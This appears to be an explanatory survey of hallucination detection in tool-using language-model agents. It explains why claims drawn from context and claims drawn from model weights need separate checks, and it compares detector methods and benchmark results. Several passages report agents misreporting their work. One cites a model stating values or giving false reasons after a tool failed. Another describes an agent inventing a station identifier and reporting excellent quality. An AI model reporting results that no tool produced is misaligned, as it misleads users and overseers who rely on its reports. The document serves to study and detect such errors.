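# Hallucination detection in language-model agents, and why in-context and in-weight knowledge must be told apart

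## What hallucination means when a model acts through tools

In research on language models, a hallucination is plausible output that is false or lacks its claimed support. The word comes from psychology, where it means perceiving something that isn't there. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) notes that computer-vision researchers had earlier used it approvingly for tasks such as filling in the missing parts of an image.

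A chatbot's hallucination is a false statement that a reader may or may not believe, but it can still do harm. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) opens with the case of Air Canada, which was held liable for its chatbot's misinformation about bereavement fares. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, calling tools and reading their results, so some of the sentences it writes are commands.

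### The agent loop

Around the model sits an ordinary program, the harness, which hands it text and runs the tools. Together they repeat a short cycle:

1. The model reads its context, meaning all the text it can draw on when it writes the next token (a word or piece of a word): instructions, conversation, documents, tool results and its own earlier output.
2. The model writes a step, which may hold some reasoning, a tool call or a final answer. A tool call is a structured request to run a function, with a function name and arguments.
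3. The harness runs the call.
4. The harness adds the result to the context, and the model reads again.

The cycle stops when the model writes a final answer. The full record of steps, calls and results is called the trajectory. *ReAct* (2022) introduced a prompting method that mixes reasoning and acting by adding free text to the actions an agent can take. Anthropic uses "agent" only for systems where the model directs the process and its own use of tools, and "workflow" for systems where a programmer has set the path in code.

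*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) formalizes one turn of the loop. Given a user's query *q*, a system prompt *s* (the developer's standing instructions) and a set of tools, the model picks a tool τ and writes a call *c*. The tool returns a payload *z* = τ(*c*), and the model writes its response *y* from *q*, *s*, *c* and *z*. The response need not agree with the payload, because the payload is one of several inputs and the model's training also shapes what it writes.

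Suppose a shop's agent has to refund a customer if the shop's policy allows it. The agent may skip the policy document and recall another shop's 90-day limit. It may open the document and misread 30 days as 60. It may call the refund tool with an order number that nobody gave it. Or it may tell the customer that the money is on its way when the tool returned an error or was never called. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent errors along similar lines: planning on unsupported premises, calling tools with made-up names or arguments, and misinterpreting what a tool returned.

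People who know hallucination from chatbots will find the invented argument the least familiar of these. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an example from a manufacturing analytics platform, where an agent could query quality records. Asked for trends at "the bonding station", the agent filled in the identifier BOND-1, which sounds right but does not exist. The query returned zero rows, which the agent took to mean no failures, so it reported excellent quality. In a follow-up experiment with 72 tool calls, the model made up 43% of the identifiers, though the tools accepted any string.

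Sethi and colleagues tested directly for false reports. In 1,024 requests for fictional data such as bank balances and stock counts, they forced the model to call a tool rigged to return nothing usable. Because the data were fictional, the model could not have learned the answers in training either. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded dishonestly on 14.10% of the 688 items in the main analysis, either stating a value without any warning or declining and giving a false reason. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's reply carried an error status. It was 0.0% when the reply did, and 45.3% when the reply carried a success status but the value was redacted. A larger model from the same family labelled the responses, and the human check covered only 30 items, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

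The harness sometimes contributes to hallucination. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 wrong runs in which a proprietary model had made no tool call. In 462 of them, the model had written an action and a final answer in the same output. The harness accepted the answer and ended the run before executing the action, so the answer stated a result that no tool had produced.

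### What happens after a false step

A reader can doubt a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent's tool call normally executes as soon as the harness parses it. The call may send a message, transfer funds or delete a record, so *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) classifies a hallucinated call as an unbounded action, though a programmer might see it as a harmless parsing error.

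An agent's errors can also spread from step to step, because whatever the model writes, and whatever a tool returns to a bad call, becomes context for the next step. In the bonding station example, the tool did return no rows, so a check that compared the agent's summary with the tool result might well have passed it. The false content was in the argument, one step earlier. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), counts this longer propagation among the main differences between agents and plain language models, along with a wider range of error types and more serious consequences.

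*StateMirror* (2026) examined 9,595 confirmed hallucinated tool calls by coding agents. When the agent recovered, it used a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens before retrying with a call that fitted its actual environment. In 30.3% of episodes, it never retried.

### In-context and in-weight knowledge

An agent can take a claim from in-context knowledge, which is information the model can read in its context, or from in-weight knowledge, which is information that training has stored in the model's weights. Weights, also called parameters, are numbers that stay fixed while the agent runs.

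Much of the literature calls in-context knowledge "contextual" and in-weight knowledge "parametric". In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difference with the question of which country borders both Belarus and Romania. They replace "Ukraine" with "Brazil" in a passage about Ukraine's borders, so the contextual answer becomes Brazil while the parametric answer is still Ukraine. They also train a baseline model to answer from the question alone, with an empty context. Asking a model a question without supporting documents, to see whether its weights hold the answer, is called a closed-book test.

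The term "in-weight" comes from research on how models learn. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) contrasted in-context learning with "in-weights" learning (their quotation marks), which may be the earliest use of the term. They trained transformers, the network design behind today's language models, on sequences of handwritten characters and labels. The in-weights test asked for the label of a character that had appeared in training but not earlier in the sequence, so only the weights could supply it. The in-context test used new characters with randomly assigned labels, so only the examples in the sequence could help. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022) applied the contrast to information as well as learning, and Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024)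 used "in-weight", without the "s", in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*.

"Knowledge" is a loose term here, because a model's weights can produce a claim without encoding a fact that supports it. There was no BOND-1 for the model to remember. It generated a statistically plausible identifier that looked exactly like a recalled one.

### Faithfulness errors and factuality errors

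A faithfulness error contradicts the context or lacks support that the context should provide, while a factuality error is false about the world, whatever the context says. The two must be checked against different sources. If the policy document allows 30 days and the agent reports 60, the document is enough to identify the error. But if the agent adds from memory that the customer's bank clears refunds in two days, checking that claim requires information from the bank.

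*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) mainly divides language-model hallucinations into failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness. Factuality failures include contradictions of known facts, such as the claim that Edison developed the first practical telephone, and fabrications that nobody can verify, such as the claim that the Eiffel Tower drove a "Parisian tiger" extinct. The faithfulness class is broader than its name suggests, because it includes ignored instructions and answers that contradict themselves as well as departures from the supplied text.

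Older papers use a different pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people annotate one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. They called a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresented material in the article and extrinsic if it added material that the article did not contain. More than 70% of the summaries had at least one hallucination, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. They called the few true ones "factual hallucinations". Ji and colleagues kept both terms and defined extrinsic output as output that the source can neither support nor contradict.

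The older terms, intrinsic and extrinsic, only partly match the newer ones, faithfulness and factuality. An intrinsic hallucination is always a faithfulness error. An extrinsic hallucination is a faithfulness error if the task required support from the source, and a factuality error if it is false, so it can be both. It is neither if it is true and the task did not require that support.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) has since redefined "extrinsic" hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data, and it excludes factuality from hallucination altogether. For example, if a model whose training ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics, the answer is out of date but consistent with its training, so it is not a hallucination. If another model reads a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and answers "Paris" when asked what the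 document says, the answer is a hallucination even though the games were in Paris. *HalluLens* separates hallucination from factuality because a model can avoid inventing things by abstaining, while only new information fixes a stale fact. This definition is hard to apply because outsiders can seldom search a model's training data, and *HalluLens* itself builds its questions on Wikipedia and assumes that the models have trained on it. For someone whose agent acts on the Tokyo answer, consistency with the training data doesn't make the answer any more useful, and under the definitions above it is a factuality error.

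The two kinds of error, factuality and faithfulness, correspond only loosely to the two kinds of knowledge, although Brink and colleagues treat the divisions as complementary. An agent that copies a wrong figure from a document makes a factuality error using in-context knowledge. The "Paris" answer happens to be correct, but it is a faithfulness error that comes from in-weight knowledge.

### What a detector can have access to

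Detection methods need at least the model's text, and some need nothing else. One is a judge, a language model prompted to look for errors in another model's output. Another is asking the model to rate its own confidence from 0 to 1. A judge can check faithfulness if it sees the whole context, but has to rely on its own in-weight knowledge if it sees only the final answer.

Some systems also expose token probabilities. At each position the model assigns a probability *p* to every token in its vocabulary, and entropy measures how widely it spreads them:

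*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, use the example of a sentence about what the Bank of Canada will do to interest rates. If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "raise", 0.3 to "cut" and 0.1 to "hold", the entropy is about 0.90 (in natural logarithms). It would be 0 if the model were certain of one word. A commercial interface may not return the full distribution. Users can then run the text through a second, open model, but that measures the second model's uncertainty.

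Repeated sampling can avoid this problem. The detector asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups, called the semantic entropy. It is about 0.50 if four out of five answers agree and 0 if all five agree. Differences in wording no longer count, but each check requires several generations. Pesaranghader and Li point out that both entropies are low when a model is confidently and consistently wrong, so neither reveals the error.

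One way to detect hallucination is to train a probe on the model's hidden states, which are the vectors that each layer computes for each token. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property such as whether a token is hallucinated. Reading the hidden states requires open weights or working at the company that owns the model.

Outside evidence means search results, databases, or a log of which tools ran. Qiu and colleagues call methods that use such evidence reference-based and the others reference-free. This distinction is less clear for agents, because the trajectory already contains tool results that the agent did not write. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) analyzes the report "you have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline". A log can show whether the agent called the mail service and how many messages came back, but checking whether they concern the deadline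 requires reading them.

### How to read a detector's results

Most detectors produce a score. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong item above a randomly chosen correct one; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose two wrong steps score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct steps score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong step scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a correct step, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

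AUC ignores where to set the alarm, and anyone who runs a detector has to set it somewhere. Here is an invented detector on 1,000 agent steps, 50 of which contain an error:

| | Error | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the step | 35 | 95 | 130 |
| Detector passes the step | 15 | 855 | 870 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of steps that contain an error, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of errors that the detector catches, 35 of 50, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of correct steps that it flags, 95 of 950, or 10%. Researchers often fix the false positive rate in advance and report the recall at that rate, in this case 70% recall at 10% false positives. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 35 of 130, or 27%. Accuracy is a poor guide because the detector gets 89% of steps right, while one that never flagged anything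 would get 95%.

On a test set with 500 errors and 500 correct steps, the same detector has the same recall and false positive rate, but its precision rises to 350 out of 400, or 87.5%. Many test sets are balanced like this one. Qiu and colleagues observe that natural hallucinations are "relatively infrequent" and costly to annotate, so they inject errors into real trajectories and evaluate on a balanced set. This is a sensible way to compare detectors, but precision on such a set is a poor guide to precision in use.

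A detector is more likely to raise a false alarm in a longer run. If it flags one correct step in ten, and its mistakes are independent of each other, a run of 30 correct steps has a 96% chance of at least one false alarm.

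## Why claims from the context and claims from the weights need separate treatment

Suppose a customer asks the shop's refund agent whether she can return a kettle. The agent's context contains an order record (kettle $48.00, shipping $6.90, carrier UPS, delivered on 3 October 2026) and a policy document that allows returns within 30 days of delivery. The agent replies with four statements, two of which are wrong.

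There are two obvious ways to check an agent's claims. A context checker compares each claim with the agent's context, and a world-fact checker compares it with public sources such as search results.

| Statement | Origin | Correct? | Context checker | World-fact checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The kettle cost $48.00." | Order record | Yes | Passes it | Finds no evidence, or raises a false alarm |
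| "Shipping cost $9.60." | Order record, misread | No | Flags it | Misses it |
| "UPS tracking numbers usually start with 1Z." | Weights | Yes | Raises a false alarm | Passes it |
| "You have 90 days to return it." | Weights, overriding the policy | No | Flags it | May miss it |

The false alarm about tracking numbers follows from the way people usually instruct context checkers. *Averaging Bias* (2026), for example, uses a strict prompt under which a summary sentence is faithful only if the source supports or trivially entails every claim in it. Any new information therefore fails, even if it is true. That makes sense for a summary, but a customer might well find the tip about tracking numbers useful.

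The world-fact checker can't check the shipping charge, because the charge appears only in the shop's records. It might also flag the kettle's price as wrong if it finds the same model on sale for $55. Its verdict on the return period depends on which pages it finds. The shop's own policy page would reveal the error, but pages from shops that do allow 90 days would seem to confirm the claim.

Running both checkers doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to decide which source is authoritative for each claim. If the system flags whatever either checker flags, it still flags the tip about tracking numbers. If it flags only what both checkers flag, it misses the wrong shipping charge.

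The right source for checking a claim may not be the one the claim came from. The agent recalled the 90-day period from training, but the period has to be checked against the policy document, so a system that sent every recalled claim to a web search would check this one in the wrong place. Knowing a claim's origin, which Brink and colleagues try to identify with probes, still helps to find the cause of an error and therefore a way to fix it.

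### What depends on the source

The most basic difference is the ground truth, which is the transcript for claims from the context and the world for claims from the weights. *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) argues that nobody can meaningfully define or detect hallucinations without separating the two kinds of knowledge. It distinguishes prompts that a model can answer only from the context, only from its weights, from both, or from neither. When the context and the weights give conflicting answers, the user's question determines which one is wrong. For example, if a document says the games took place on Mars, "Paris" is wrong when the user asks what the document says, and right when the user asks where the games took place.

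The difference matters in practice when the data is private. No public source lists the customer's shipping charge, and a shop may not want to send her order to a search engine. *HalluciNot* (2025) addresses this problem for businesses. It sorts answers into four categories with different detection methods, and separates claims based on the supplied context from claims of common knowledge. Its detector, HDM-2, checks both kinds of claim, and developers can adapt it to a company's own knowledge without changing the component that checks claims against the context.

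The remedies differ too. To correct the misread shipping charge, the agent should reread the order record. If a fact about the carrier is doubtful, the agent should look it up, and say that it doesn't know if it finds nothing. The 90-day claim came from the weights, but the agent should correct it by reading the policy.

A wrong answer doesn't reveal which remedy it needs. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, it may have learned a falsehood in training, or a passage in its context may have misled it. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) separates these cases with a closed-book test on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. It takes six answers to the original prompt, then removes the passages and compares how likely the model finds the correct and the wrong answer. If *m* is the difference between their log-likelihoods, the test score is

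*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m*))

A model that finds the correct answer nine times as likely as the wrong one has *m* ≈ 2.2 and *p* = 0.9. A stable error counts as distraction by the context only when this score strongly favours the correct answer. The causes vary between datasets, with the "wrong knowledge" category making up between 0% and 47.6% of items across five test sets. The test does not apply to the shipping charge, though, because training would not have put that in the weights.

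Not all recall errors need a lookup. *HACK* (2025) uses closed-book questions to separate hallucinations where the model lacks the fact from those where it has the fact but answers wrongly. It provokes errors on facts the model has by changing the prompt, so a better prompt may sometimes fix them.

### Faithful answers to false documents

A context checker compares the answer only with the context, so it misses errors in the context itself. If the shop cut its return period to 14 days last week and nobody updated the document, the agent's answer of "30 days" passes the check but is wrong. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two stages for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search places documents in the context before the model answers. The first stage keeps only passages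 that have a high chance of coming from the correct source, and the second estimates whether the answer is consistent with them.

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) show in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* how badly a faithfulness score can fail on false documents. They had GPT-4o rewrite half of the retrieved passages for four question sets, changing details such as dates, people and places. They then used the prediction rejection ratio to measure how well various scores picked out a small Llama model's false answers. This ratio measures how much accuracy improves when a system withholds its most doubtful answers. A ratio of 0 is no better than withholding at random, and 1 is perfect.

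AlignScore, which estimates whether the passages support an answer, scored 0.207 at detecting false answers with the original passages and −0.028 with the corrupted ones. The model's probability of giving the same answer without the passages scored 0.412, so a measure that didn't use the passages detected false answers much better.

This worked because the questions were about public facts, many of which the model had presumably learned. The shop's new 14-day limit is not in any model's weights, so the refund agent would need a way to tell that the document is out of date.

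### How context changes the model's confidence

Many detectors use the model's own uncertainty as a warning sign, but context can remove that warning. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, AAAI-26, 2026) examines how correct and misleading context affect confabulation (fluent but incorrect output).

Three open models, Fanar1-9b, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, two datasets that come with supporting passages. Each model answered with no context, with correct context and with misleading context. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the misleading passages for 2,000 HotpotQA questions and 1,000 from Natural Questions. The models gave 15 answers per question in each condition, and GPT-4.1 mini marked them. A question counted as mostly correct if more than 60% of the answers were right, and as mostly wrong if fewer than 40% were.

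The measure of uncertainty uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. If *a*₁ to *a*ₖ are the *K* highest logits at some position, the epistemic uncertainty is

EU = *K* / Σ(*aₖ* + 1)

Higher logits mean lower uncertainty. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B has to name the president of the United States. Without context, its top logit is 30.62, for "Joe". After it reads a passage claiming that "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 election, its top logit is 45.28, for the beginning of the invented name. The five logits they list for each case give an uncertainty of about 0.045 without context and 0.033 with the false passage.

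In the full experiment, too, correct passages moved the share of right answers towards 100%, and misleading passages moved it towards zero. Zhou and colleagues then looked at the questions where the context had changed the outcome. Uncertainty fell when a correct passage turned mostly wrong answers into mostly correct ones. When a misleading passage did the reverse, uncertainty should ideally have risen, because the model had been able to answer correctly on its own, but it stayed low and varied less in all three models, most of all in Gemma3-12B.

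The instructions probably account for some of this. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025), an extended version of the study, includes the prompt for answering with context, which told the models to use only the facts in the sources and to say so if those were insufficient. A model that repeated a false passage was therefore following the prompt, and high confidence was reasonable as confidence about what the passage said. The comparison also leaves out questions on which the model was not misled by the false passage. A fourth model, gpt-oss-20B, had relatively stable uncertainty under misleading context, though Zhou and colleagues tested it only on Natural Questions.

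These conditions are realistic for an agent, because developers usually want it to follow its documents. Its confidence is then weak evidence about whether the documents are true.

Zhou and colleagues also trained probes to predict wrong answers from hidden states. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, probes that averaged the hidden states of several tokens reached an AUC of 0.733 to 0.761, compared with 0.545 to 0.597 for the answer's average log-probability. On TriviaQA, the two approaches performed about equally well. These tests concerned answers from the weights, so they don't show whether a probe would catch an answer caused by a false passage in the context.

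*The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) compared detectors on both kinds of error, using six open models. Semantic entropy worked best on questions the models had to answer from their weights, because a model that lacks a fact tends to give varied answers. It worked poorly when the passage in the context was incomplete, contradicted real-world facts or contradicted itself, because the models' wrong answers were consistent. For Qwen-2.5-7B on self-contradictory passages, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.469, slightly worse than chance, while a method that combines token probabilities with the model's attention to its input reached 0.722. Hajji and colleagues tuned a parameter of the attention method on the same benchmarks, which raises its score but doesn't explain why semantic entropy failed. Over all datasets together, semantic entropy scored 0.772 for the same model, so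 the overall score doesn't show how poorly it did on self-contradictory passages.

Attention matters in a different way when the weights override a document, as in the 90-day claim. Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, studied answers by a small model, Qwen3-0.6b, to questions about company financial reports. For each sentence of an answer they computed two scores:

- The external context score is the similarity in meaning between the sentence and the part of the document to which the model attended most.
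- The parametric knowledge score is the change in the model's next-token prediction when the hidden state passes through a feed-forward layer, a part of the network associated with stored knowledge.

Hallucinated answers had lower context scores and, in the later layers, higher parametric scores. A classifier trained on these scores caught 90% of the hallucinated answers, but only 64% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. Tan and colleagues defined hallucination relative to the document, so their method might well flag the true tip about tracking numbers along with the wrong return period. An answer that relies heavily on the context can also be false, as Zhou and colleagues showed with misleading passages.

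### RAGognizer: training on context errors alone

If the two kinds of error left the same traces, a detector trained on one would also find the other. Ridder and colleagues tested this in April 2026 with a detector called RAGognizer.

The training data had to consist of questions that the models could not answer from their weights. The facts therefore came from Wikipedia and had references dated after 23 May 2024, too late for the four Llama and Mistral models in the study to have learned them. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote questions about these facts. In 2,315 prompts, the context included the passage with the answer, and in another 2,308 it held only similar but irrelevant passages. The four models produced 18,492 answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the unsupported tokens. One person checked 100 of the answers and largely agreed with the marking, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall)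 of 95.4%.

RAGognizer adds a small neural network to the middle layer of a language model. The network reads each token's hidden state and estimates the probability that the token is hallucinated. An ordinary probe leaves the language model unchanged, but here Ridder and colleagues trained both together to minimize a combined loss:

*L* = *L*(language) + λ · *L*(detection)

The language loss penalizes poor predictions of the next token, and the detection loss penalizes wrong hallucination labels. Setting λ to 1 gives the two losses equal weight. The detection loss also trains small sets of weights added to the language model, so that its hidden states separate supported from unsupported tokens more clearly.

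This training also made the models hallucinate less. For Llama-2-7B, the share of hallucinated answers fell from 56.98% to 13.29%, while ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers reduced it only to 43.83%. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 5.57% to 3.59%.

Ridder and colleagues tested whether the detector would work beyond context errors, using questions from ConflictQA about popular subjects. They assumed the models had learned the answers in training. The context contradicted that knowledge, agreed with it, or was absent. The table gives the AUC for whole answers as a percentage, where 50 is chance. Rows are sorted by the score without context, from best to worst.

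| Detector | No context | Context agrees with weights | Context contradicts weights | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallucinationProbes | 72.29 | 97.35 | 85.13 | 85.20 |
| RAGognizer | 69.26 | 96.11 | 93.81 | 89.33 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 68.49 | 98.14 | 95.41 | 91.65 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 66.75 | 93.72 | 84.73 | 82.18 |
| DeBERTa-v3 (entailment) | 63.54 | 97.37 | 93.36 | 83.73 |
| Perplexity | 61.84 | 81.28 | 82.71 | 74.53 |
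| Semantic entropy | 61.58 | 65.56 | 70.20 | 65.12 |
| DeBERTa-v3 (contradiction) | 61.01 | 96.26 | 91.05 | 72.95 |
| HDM2-3B | 58.91 | 96.72 | 94.62 | 87.63 |
| INSIDE (EigenScore) | 58.83 | 64.78 | 62.52 | 61.20 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 48.98 | 97.37 | 93.01 | 85.55 |
| LettuceDetect-L | 30.85 | 96.56 | 93.50 | 74.01 |

Perplexity uses the model's token probabilities, and semantic entropy uses repeated answers from the model. HallucinationProbes, RAGognizer and INSIDE use the model's internal states. The other seven detectors use only text.

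Every detector did worst without context. RAGognizer dropped to 69.26%, at least 24 points below its results with context. LettuceDetect-L fell far below chance, so it usually rated a correct answer as more suspicious than a wrong one. HDM2-3B, a version of the *HalluciNot* detector, scored only 58.91%, although its developers built it to catch errors of common knowledge too. The combined scores hide much of this weakness. MiniCheck-7B has the highest combined score, 91.65%, but reached only 68.49% without context.

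HallucinationProbes has a different weakness. It is trained to judge claims mainly against in-weight knowledge, and it did best of all without context, at 72.29%. But it scored 12 points lower when the context contradicted the weights than when the two agreed.

The drop can't all be attributed to RAGognizer's training. Without context, a detector has no text to compare the answer with, which makes the task harder for any method, and RAGognizer finished only three points behind HallucinationProbes. ConflictQA was also new to RAGognizer, and detectors often do worse on unfamiliar datasets. Ridder and colleagues' conclusion that the signals for the two kinds of error overlap but are not identical seems fair.

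Small differences in the table are weak evidence, because the study ran the methods that need repeated answers on only 100 prompts per condition. The study also covers only single questions and answers, not agents working through several steps. None of its three conditions quite matches the tip about tracking numbers, where the agent has a context that doesn't cover the point.

### Claims that combine both sources

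One objection to the distinction is that many claims draw on both the context and the weights. Some are easy to split. For example, "Your $48.00 kettle came by UPS, whose tracking numbers usually start with 1Z" contains several claims, and a system can check each against the appropriate source. Fadeeva and colleagues use GPT-4o to split long answers into single claims.

"Your kettle arrived on a Saturday" is harder to split. The date comes from the order record, and the day of the week comes from knowledge of the calendar. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, call such sentences out-dependent. If *D* is the document, *E* is outside knowledge and *s* is the sentence, the definition is

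*D* ⊭ *s* and (*E* ∪ *D*) ⊨ *s*

The sentence follows from the document combined with outside knowledge, but not from the document alone. One example is a summary stating that the golfer Jack Nicklaus won the Masters Tournament six times. The document mentions only his green jackets, so the reader has to know that the winner of the Masters receives one.

Out-dependent sentences are common. Two annotators labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries by several models, and on average about 9% were out-dependent. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were hallucinated. If GPT-5's rate of out-dependent sentences is close to that average, a strict context checker would raise more false alarms over them than it would find real hallucinations.

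Some claims draw on both the context and the weights, so we shouldn't force every claim into one category or the other. Checking these mixed claims still requires keeping the two sources apart. The definition by Ding and colleagues separates them explicitly, but it assumes that the document and outside knowledge never contradict each other, so it can't be used on an out-of-date policy.

Fadeeva and colleagues avoid a hard choice by using probabilities. Their method, FRANQ, estimates the chance that a claim is true as

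P(true) = P(faithful) · P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) · P(true | unfaithful)

Suppose the context probably doesn't support a claim, so P(faithful) is 0.2. If the claim has a 95% chance of being true when it is faithful and a 60% chance when it isn't, its overall probability of being true is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.67. For long answers, the estimate for unfaithful claims comes from running the model again without the documents. Replacing the graded faithfulness score with a yes-or-no decision consistently made the results worse.

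Inferred claims raise a different problem. The agent can work out from the delivery date and the 30-day policy that the customer has until 2 November. The context doesn't state that date, and the agent didn't recall it from training. Ding and colleagues would call the claim implicitly supported, because the documents imply it.

Treating the date as a contextual claim gives the right ground truth but can suggest the wrong remedy. An agent that arrives at 5 November may have read both documents correctly and miscounted, in which case a calculator would help more than rereading the policy. Computation errors therefore need their own category. *When the Wrong Key Wins* describes a test for them in maths word problems, which removes the story, keeps the chain of calculations with the results blanked out, and checks whether the model can complete it. If a model passes this test but fails the original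 problem, it can do the arithmetic, so the error lies in how it used the text.

### If only the truth matters

A customer may not care where an answer came from as long as it is true. Fadeeva and colleagues similarly argue that a true statement should not count as a hallucination merely because the retrieved documents don't support it, and that finding false claims matters more than finding unfaithful ones. By this standard, the tip about tracking numbers is acceptable.

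Yet FRANQ uses the distinction to estimate truth, so its results test whether the distinction helps someone who cares only about truth. It helps a little. On short answers, the main version of FRANQ had a larger area under the precision-recall curve than the best competing method for all four models, but the lead was only 0.002 to 0.022, and the smallest lead was well within the margin of error. On long answers, it came first for two of the four models. The long answers were also somewhat artificial, because the prompt instructed the models to take equal numbers of claims from the context and from their own knowledge.

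The long-answer data left out claims that nobody could verify as true or false. For a refund agent, that would exclude much of what matters to the customer, such as what she paid and when her parcel arrived. In practice, those claims can only be checked against the record.

A truth-only standard also passes correct guesses. Suppose the agent never opens the policy document and answers "30 days" because many shops allow 30 days. The answer is true, so it passes, but the agent will keep giving it after the shop changes its policy.

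## Finding out which source a claim came from

When the refund agent tells the customer she has 90 days to return the kettle, nothing in the sentence shows where the number came from. The four main ways to find out, from least to most demanding, are searching the context for the claim, removing the passage that supports it, asking the question without any documents, and training a probe on the model's hidden states.

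### Searching the context, or asking the model

A search looks for the claim in the context, word for word or by meaning, and doesn't require running the agent again. If the claim isn't there, as with the 90 days, the agent recalled it, inferred it or made it up. If the claim is there, the context could have supplied it, but that doesn't prove it did. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, point out that search systems often retrieve documents that were also in the model's training data. A model that ignores such a document can write the same sentence from memory.

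An agent's own output complicates the search. If the agent recalls "90 days" in its second step and repeats it in its sixth, a search at the sixth step will find the claim in the context. The search therefore has to go back to the claim's first appearance and check whether it came from a document, a tool, the user or the agent itself.

Asking a model where its answer came from takes one more question. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) examines how four open models respond. With "The capital of France is Paris" in the context, a model answers "Paris" and gives the context as its source. With a sentence about Canada instead, it still answers "Paris" but gives its own knowledge as the source. To test whether models reread the document when asked about the source, Afendulev and colleagues edited the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for each token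 a model has processed. Removing or replacing the document's entries after the model had answered never changed the reported source. Copying in the entries for the question and answer from a run with a different document changed it every time, even though the question and answer were worded identically.

The reported source therefore depends on a trace that the model leaves while answering, but the report can still be wrong. Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs in which the unedited model had given the expected answer and source, so the experiment doesn't measure how accurate such reports usually are. The trace may also just reflect that a supporting document was available, whether or not the model used it.

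### Removing or replacing the passage

The next test is to remove the supporting passage and run the step again. If the agent stops mentioning a 30-day limit once the policy document is gone, its claim depended on the document. The new run must reprocess everything after the passage, because the cache experiment shows that later tokens carry traces of a document. It must also leave out any notes in which the agent repeated the claim. Answers can vary from run to run, so a careful test needs several runs with the passage and several without.

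An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the agent may have taken the claim from the passage the first time even though it can also produce it without the passage. For example, it might well answer "30 days" with or without the policy.

Yu and colleagues instead compared a model's hidden states with and without a Wikipedia passage in the context, and used the differences to predict whether the model had trained on the passage. The AUC was between 0.71 and 0.95 across nine models, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for methods based on the probability of the text. They stress that this doesn't identify the source of any single answer, because a model that has trained on a passage may still take its answer from the context. Their labels are also doubtful. They counted passages from after February 2018 as new to the models, but all the models date from years later and may have trained on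 those passages too.

Replacing the passage with a false one gives a clearer result than removing it. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". If the model continues with "Japanese", it has used the context, and if it continues with "English", its weights. Any other answer doesn't show which source it used. The false statements use the words to which the model assigns the lowest probability, so it's unlikely to have learned the statements in training.

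Brink and colleagues object that such tests show which source the model follows when the two disagree, while a user usually wants to know which source it used when nobody had planted a contradiction.

### Closed-book tests

One answer to a closed-book question is weak evidence of what a model knows, because the model may guess correctly or miss a fact it usually gets right. *HACK* therefore collects six answers, one generated by always choosing the most probable next token and five sampled with some randomness. A fact counts as known if all six answers are correct and as unknown if none are. By this standard, Llama-3.1-8B knew the answers to 66.0% of TriviaQA questions and didn't know 30.6%, so only 3.4% fell in between.

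Passing the test shows that the weights can supply a fact, but not that they supplied it on a particular occasion. Failing doesn't prove that the weights lack the fact, since another wording of the prompt might have elicited it. Brink and colleagues use a more lenient test, in which a fact counts as known if any of three prompts elicits it. This suits their purpose because they need to be confident that the model can't recall the facts they label unknown.

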